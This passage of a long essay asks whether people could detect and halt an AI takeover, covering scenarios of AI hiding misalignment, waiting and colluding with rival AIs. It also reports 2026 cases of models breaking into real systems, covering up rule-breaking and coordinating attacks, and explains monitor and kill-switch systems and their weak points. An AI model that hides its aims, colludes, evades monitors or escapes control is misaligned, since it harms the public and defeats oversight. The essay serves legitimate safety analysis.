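An AI might behave well for years without planning a takeover, then attempt one when its situation changes. In her essay for Cold Takes, Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex by rewarding it for good work on many different tasks. While people control the rewards, Alex can get the most reward by appearing safe. Later, many copies of Alex transform the economy so quickly that people can no longer follow the details of their work. Seizing control then becomes a better way for Alex to get rewards, or almost anything else it might want.

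If people caught Alex in an early attempt, Magma's obvious response would be to penalise the attempt in training, but Cotra thinks this would probably make Alex "more patient and calculating". If so, people who stopped one attempt might see fewer warnings before the next. Her story assumes that Magma races ahead and takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She uses these assumptions to show what could happen without further measures, and does not claim that they are true.

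The misaligned AI in *AI 2027*, Agent-4, is doing most of its company's research in September 2027. It makes no dramatic move, such as trying to escape from its data centre, because as long as it seems trustworthy, the company will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, Agent-5.

Waiting nearly ruins Agent-4's plan. After researchers find it out, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes only six to four to keep using it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarizes the story's other ending, in which the company shuts Agent-4 down. Whether the strategy of waiting succeeds therefore depends on a decision by ten people.

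In the story, Agent-4 designs its replacement, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. That requires solving the alignment problem that its human developers failed to solve. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies, each a better researcher than any human and working at 60 times human speed. A less capable AI that waited for its successor might be helping to build something that did not share its goals.

By the end of 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug". It prefers to gain influence through useful advice, lobbying and office politics. Its rival, China's most advanced AI, understands what it is doing. The two make a deal, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces them.

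Consensus-1 has no rival, and people trust it more each week that nothing goes wrong. In the waiting model, h is close to zero, so even a small improvement in its chances is worth a long delay. It waits until 2030, by which time its factories have spread around the world.

In the AI Futures Project's follow-up, the leading company has two strong competitors, each only a month behind. Such close competition could make waiting much riskier, since an AI that waited a year might face several others at least as capable. But as the deal in *AI 2027* suggests, rival AIs might also cooperate against people. *AI 2027* acknowledges that guessing the strategy of such systems is like predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

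### What real systems did in 2026

AI systems have misbehaved in ways a patient AI would avoid. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems during tests.

In September Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four cases. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. Each was told it had no internet access, but the testers had left it connected by mistake. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time.

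In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence otherwise. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

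In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, though it continued in most reruns. The fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has not yet studied it in as much depth.

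Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. This is very different from Agent-4's behaviour. The models used their abilities to finish an exercise rather than saving them for a better opportunity, and this led to a public investigation. They may also lack one of Carlsmith's conditions, since nothing they did showed an interest in what happened after the task ended.

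It is hard to judge an AI's intentions from what it writes. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told no outside observer would see its answers.

Other cases look more like deliberate misconduct. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, tried in rare test cases to cover up its own rule-breaking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack, over several days, on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many AIs working together without permission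 would be useful in a takeover, but this attack was also discovered.

### Do clumsy failures tell people about capable systems?

These incidents are evidence against the strong version of the reply, that people will get no warning. If AI systems become more capable gradually, some will misbehave before they are clever enough to know when misbehaving is unwise. People can then study the failures while the damage is still limited. But the warnings came late. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed that its models could behave this badly, and the company found the four cases only by searching old records.

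The incidents are much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do. A misaligned AI that could judge its chances accurately might behave well for the reasons in the waiting model. Its good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety, because an aligned AI would behave well too. People would learn more from situations in which the two would act differently, but a capable AI might recognise them as tests.

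Tests of newer models are also hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The drop could come from better training or from the effect Cotra feared, in which penalties teach an AI to be more careful about when it misbehaves. But an AI that was good at waiting would be unlikely to misbehave in about 30% of tests, so these models probably are not following a long-term plan. Anthropic is cautious about the result because, before doing harm, the newer models always wrote that they were in a simulation, which this time was true.

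METR's reviews explain why the present level of risk is a poor guide to future risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or confidence that the models were aligned. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

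This reason for reassurance will weaken as the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of experience with earlier models. But it lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models become larger.

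### A version without a plan

People could also lose control even if no AI waits for an opportunity. Suppose a company lets an AI manage an electricity grid and trains it to keep costs and power cuts low. The AI finds that the manual control rooms are expensive and rarely used. It openly recommends closing them, and the company agrees. The company then stops training people to run the grid, which saves more money. Fifteen years later, the public wants the grid run differently, but the AI keeps putting cost first and nobody is left who could take over.

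The AI in this example had aims slightly different from what people wanted, and the difference mattered only once people depended on it. The AI never lied or sought power. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list economic displacement and human enfeeblement among hazardous social conditions, separately from the release of a dangerous misaligned AI. They also argue that AI could conceivably lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. They offer these scenarios as things to avoid, not as predictions.

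This version does not need the third premise, because the AI has nothing to hide, and the waiting model does not apply to it. Replacing the AI with a newer one with similar aims would not help much, since the company would still have no trained operators. This version also fits the commercial side of the reply well, because each step saves money and nobody has to want the final result.

It would probably give people far more warning, though. The AI's aims would show in its daily work, and people could correct it many times before they came to depend on it completely. The result becomes a takeover when people try to take back control and cannot. If they remain content to let AI run their industries, nobody has taken control against their will. Some would accept even a large transfer of wealth and power to AIs, as long as it happened peacefully and lawfully.

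A grid company that kept its manual control room would have to pay for staff and equipment it hoped never to need, while a competitor without those expenses could charge less.

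## Can people still stop what they are building?

A law could require every grid company to keep its manual control room, so that no company would lose customers by keeping one. People can solve this kind of problem by acting together, and they can see the AI boom happening. The fourth premise of the commercial build-out reply is that by the time people can see an AI's aims, they can no longer stop it. Testing this premise requires asking separately whether people can block new construction, halt AI systems that are already running, and refuse to give AI control of what people build.

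### Blocking construction

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centre opponents won almost all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

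These votes support part of Lee's argument. He expected local people to ask what a large building was for and to stop it if they disliked the answer, and they have now stopped some buildings whose purpose was ordinary. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of US data-centre projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the three months after that. Only $18 billion of the first figure was for blocked projects, and the rest was for delayed ones. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, with a combined 4.7 GW, which is less than OpenAI's lease in Pike County, Ohio, alone.

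Developers can also keep building in an area after a local defeat. Microsoft dropped a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, but went on building its Fairwater site in neighbouring Mount Pleasant. Tucson's city council refused to annex the land for a data centre called Project Blue, so the developer switched to a cooling system that needs much less water and carried on outside the city limits. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board voted against rezoning farmland for a data centre. The developer sued, the township settled within weeks, and the land is now a Stargate site. Three cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but SemiAnalysis's forecast for North America barely changed over six months, so blocked projects have probably slowed the boom very little so far.

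Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water and air pollution, not about who will control the AI. A town that rejects a data centre for these reasons still prevents it from being built there. But a company can meet such objections by paying more for electricity and recycling its water, and Microsoft promised in January 2026 to do both. Some concessions could even make an AI harder to stop. If neighbours worry about their bills, the company can generate its own power, and no utility could then disconnect the site.

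A town also has no power over the next county, let alone another country. Local votes could slow the boom a great deal if hundreds of places copied them, but stopping it would require national laws and probably an agreement between the United States and China.

### Halting systems that are running

OpenAI twice halted some of its most important work in 2026. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI says the new security measures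 brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI announced a second pause in late September, this time covering all training and testing of its most capable models. On 20 September, one of its agents had got from a training environment onto the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and employees had to shut it down about two and a half hours after the alert.

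OpenAI has since described a central system, *Control Room*, that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they can send the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. A model needs computing power for every piece of text it produces. When the job next requests some, the software that runs the model checks whether the job is marked as stopped and, if so, refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire. If Control Room breaks down or somebody switches it off, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

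At 30 tokens a second, an agent could write about 1,000 tokens in 35 seconds, compared with 270,000 in two and a half hours. But deciding to halt an agent can take much longer than halting it. In August OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work.

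Control Room also works only on jobs that request its permission, so a stolen copy of a model running on somebody else's chips would never check the list. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, and the company has separate procedures for shutting down its public services. It refuses every request after a breakdown, which is a good defence against an AI that crashes the system but a weaker one against an AI that quietly makes it approve everything, the kind of attack Shulman worries about. Experts cited by Stan also doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them.

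These pauses still count against the fourth premise. A company in a fierce race stopped valuable work because of misbehaviour that had done limited damage, and no law forced it to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. But the second pause applied to only one company, which would decide when its safeguards were good enough to start again.

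A longer halt would need rivals to join. Sam Altman told employees in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be hard to reach. Anthropic argued in August that its existing safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies had slowed some releases but "neither is stopping". Condon reports that the heads of both have called for a slowdown, while President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

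Halting research doesn't halt construction of the physical base either. In the same month as its second pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power. The company had other uses for any chips that a pause left idle, so it still had a strong reason to keep adding more.

### What the law allows

US lawmakers have proposed several ways to force a halt. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the first three proposals in the table, all major federal ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) covers the proposed ban on superintelligence, and Stan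 covers the measures on emergency shutdown.

| Measure | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Create the regulator, but set no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm from unintended actions, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
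| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sen. Bernie Sanders, Rep. Greg Casar) | Outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development | Introduced in September, not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down | Introduced in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Sen. John Kennedy) | Require a means of shutdown, but leave it with the companies | Blocked by Sen. Rand Paul in September |
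| California executive order (Gov. Gavin Newsom) | Tell state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works | Signed on 18 September |

These measures regulate AI models and the companies that develop them, but mostly don't restrict the physical base. A company could obey them all and still build data centres, power stations and robot factories as fast as it liked. The measures also take effect slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would start 18 months after it passed. If sales of computing power keep doubling every nine months, companies will by then be buying it at four times the rate they were when the Act passed.

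Casar has also called for a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, and made it a priority for the next Congress. In an early December speech, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and repeated his demand for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

Some opponents have gone to court instead. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and uses the companies' own warnings about danger to humanity as evidence, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A victory could stop five of the leading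 developers without a new law. But a case about a danger that nobody has yet seen is likely to be harder than the one over the turbines at Southaven, which involves a familiar kind of pollution and has still taken the courts months.

### Does stopping get more expensive every year?

Supporters of the reply can accept that people could stop most of this today and still expect them to lose that ability, because each year of dependence makes a halt dearer. A government weighing the decision might order a halt if:

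chance that the danger is real × loss the halt would prevent > cost of the halt

If the cost of a halt doubled every two years while the possible loss from a disaster stayed the same, a government that would order a halt today over a 1% chance of disaster would need a 32% chance in ten years (1% × 2^5). People would want stronger and stronger evidence before using the shutdown switches, so an AI would not have to disable them. The doubling time is only illustrative, but there is some evidence that dependence on AI is growing.

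Dependence on AI in everyday work is still limited. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of US employees use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. If most employers lost AI tomorrow, they could probably carry on with their current staff, who did the same jobs without it a few years ago.

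Financial markets already depend on the boom more heavily. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have led to some growth elsewhere. A government that banned new data centres would risk an immediate financial bust, with losses for lenders and pension savers, before anybody missed the work that the AI would have done.

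Governments have also begun to rely on particular AI models. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. He gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court. Phasing out one company's models was much easier than giving up AI altogether, because the military could switch to another company's models, but it still needed months.

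Dependence could also reduce people's power to demand a halt. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said, and he expects AI to end that need. If most people lived on government payments, he thinks, they would have to become something like full-time activists to improve their position. People without jobs would also be unable to strike to stop the machines.

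Some halts would be more disruptive than others. A pause in training would disrupt customers little at first, because they could keep using existing models. Halting one dangerous model would disrupt them more, though an older model may be able to do much of its work. Shutting down all AI at once would be by far the most disruptive, and a government would need to do that only if it couldn't tell which systems were safe.

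### Switches, owners and defenders

One reason to think people can still stop what they are building is that they own it, hold the passwords, employ the guards and can cut the power. Oracle and OpenAI can each halt work at Abilene, and a gas company could stop Colossus 2 within hours. An AI would therefore have to defeat or deceive people who started with the legal and physical advantages.

Ownership is less useful if people get their information and instructions from the system they are supposed to control. One reader at Understanding AI gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers pick and pack goods as the software directs. An AI that took over the software could send goods anywhere without the workers suspecting anything. The reader also imagined an AI rerouting drivers through Google Maps. The reply was that it would be hard to go from causing traffic jams to controlling the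 world, and another reader expected people to set aside their political differences as soon as they suspected an AI of trying to take over.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that people would have AI on their side too. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI in that story gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

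Buterin's main example is the engineered disease that kills almost everyone in the story. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid testing and isolation by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. One person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would bring that to one or fewer and the outbreak would die out. A tenfold cut would not be enough for measles, and an AI could design something worse. Buterin agrees that such an attack would still be extremely dangerous, but thinks that a good chance of even partial failure could deter a powerful AI from trying. In Carlsmith's comparison, better defences lower the chance of success.

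Buterin thinks software security will eventually favour the defender as well, because developers will use AI to find the bugs in their code before they release it. He wants people to guard against persuasion with an AI that runs on their own devices and works only for them. He says defences on this scale require that local authorities the leading AI doesn't control run physical security, that the AI can't hack all their defences at once, and that it doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

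Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Buterin point by point on the forum LessWrong, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He wrote that in the racing ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal assistant Buterin wants doesn't exist. In the discussion, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made the objection more general. The defences would come from AI, and in the story all the best AIs are allied. If a defence would prevent their takeover, they could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. Demski thought even hundreds of competing AI companies might not solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

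Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought note on the industrial explosion, suggested a way to catch such sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence against the AI and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. He noted that outsiders can already list things OpenAI could do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that nobody treats its failure to do them as proof of bad intentions. Another commenter replied that pressure from the whole company would have more effect than pressure from a few worried outsiders. Kokotajlo agreed, but said he had imagined that the company's leaders would trust the AI.

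Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much a six-month lead would matter. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose. Davidson thought the gap might not matter much, since a takeover that needed new factories and robots would take years to prepare. The need for a large physical base helps the defenders, as long as at least one capable AI is really on their side and its owners are free to use it.

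OpenAI's current practice fits both positions. The company expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a period when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. It urged governments to get advanced AI to defenders quickly. Demski's objection applies whenever a company uses one of its models to check another that it trained similarly, because both may have the same faults.

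Good monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimated that its new system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that monitored all its work at that rate would need about one in six of its chips for monitoring (0.2 ÷ 1.2), while a competitor that skipped monitoring could use those chips to serve paying customers.

### Keeping people in control of the base

Several proposals would let companies build the physical base but prevent AI from controlling it. Lee would keep AI out of control of weapons and key infrastructure. A reader of Understanding AI suggested keeping critical systems off the internet altogether, as intelligence agencies presumably do with their own networks. This would make outside attacks much harder, but it would not protect against an AI that the owner had installed on those systems.

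A more specific proposal, from a reader, would require one on-site operator for every ten repair robots and let only officers direct police or military robots. If an economy had 100 million robots and one in 20 repaired other machines, those five million repair robots would need 500,000 operators at any moment, or 1.5 million over three shifts. An AI would then need far more people than the few thousand a single company could employ.

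The rule would also be fairly cheap. If operators earned $40,000 a year, three shifts would add $12,000 a year to the cost of each repair robot. That is 5% of the $240,000 worth of work that Davidson and Hadshar think a robot could do in a year. But operators would add very little control if they just followed instructions through an earpiece. They must understand the work well enough to notice when something is wrong, and be free to refuse.

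The reader who wanted to ban dexterous robots argued that a ban must work worldwide against a minority who would gain by breaking it. The reader also thought a ban could win support as a way to protect jobs, even if nobody believed in an AI takeover. The November votes suggest that this could work, since people worried about bills and rivers have restricted data centres more effectively than people worried about superintelligence.

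Buterin's proposals concern the balance of power. He wants governments to use locally developed and open-source technology for physical security, so that no single AI runs all of it. He also thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow dangerous AI. Few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that print them, so inspectors would have few plants to visit. He expects military organisations to demand an exemption and considers them the main source of risk, so a treaty that exempted them might not cover the systems that matter most.

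Any of these rules would work better if people knew how much AI still depended on them. In her debate with Lee, Cotra proposed starting with simple questions, such as how much of the physical work machines already do at TSMC and in power production. If AI now needs 30 million people and that number halves every year, it will fall to 1,000 in about 15 years, but the drop from 10,000 to 1,000 will take only a little over three years. The number could also fall suddenly if one new robot could do many different jobs.

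A government that tracked this number could set a minimum for it in advance. Without a minimum, each step would look too small to argue about. A mine replacing its last ten mechanics with robots would hardly seem a matter for a national parliament, even if thousands of other mines were doing the same.
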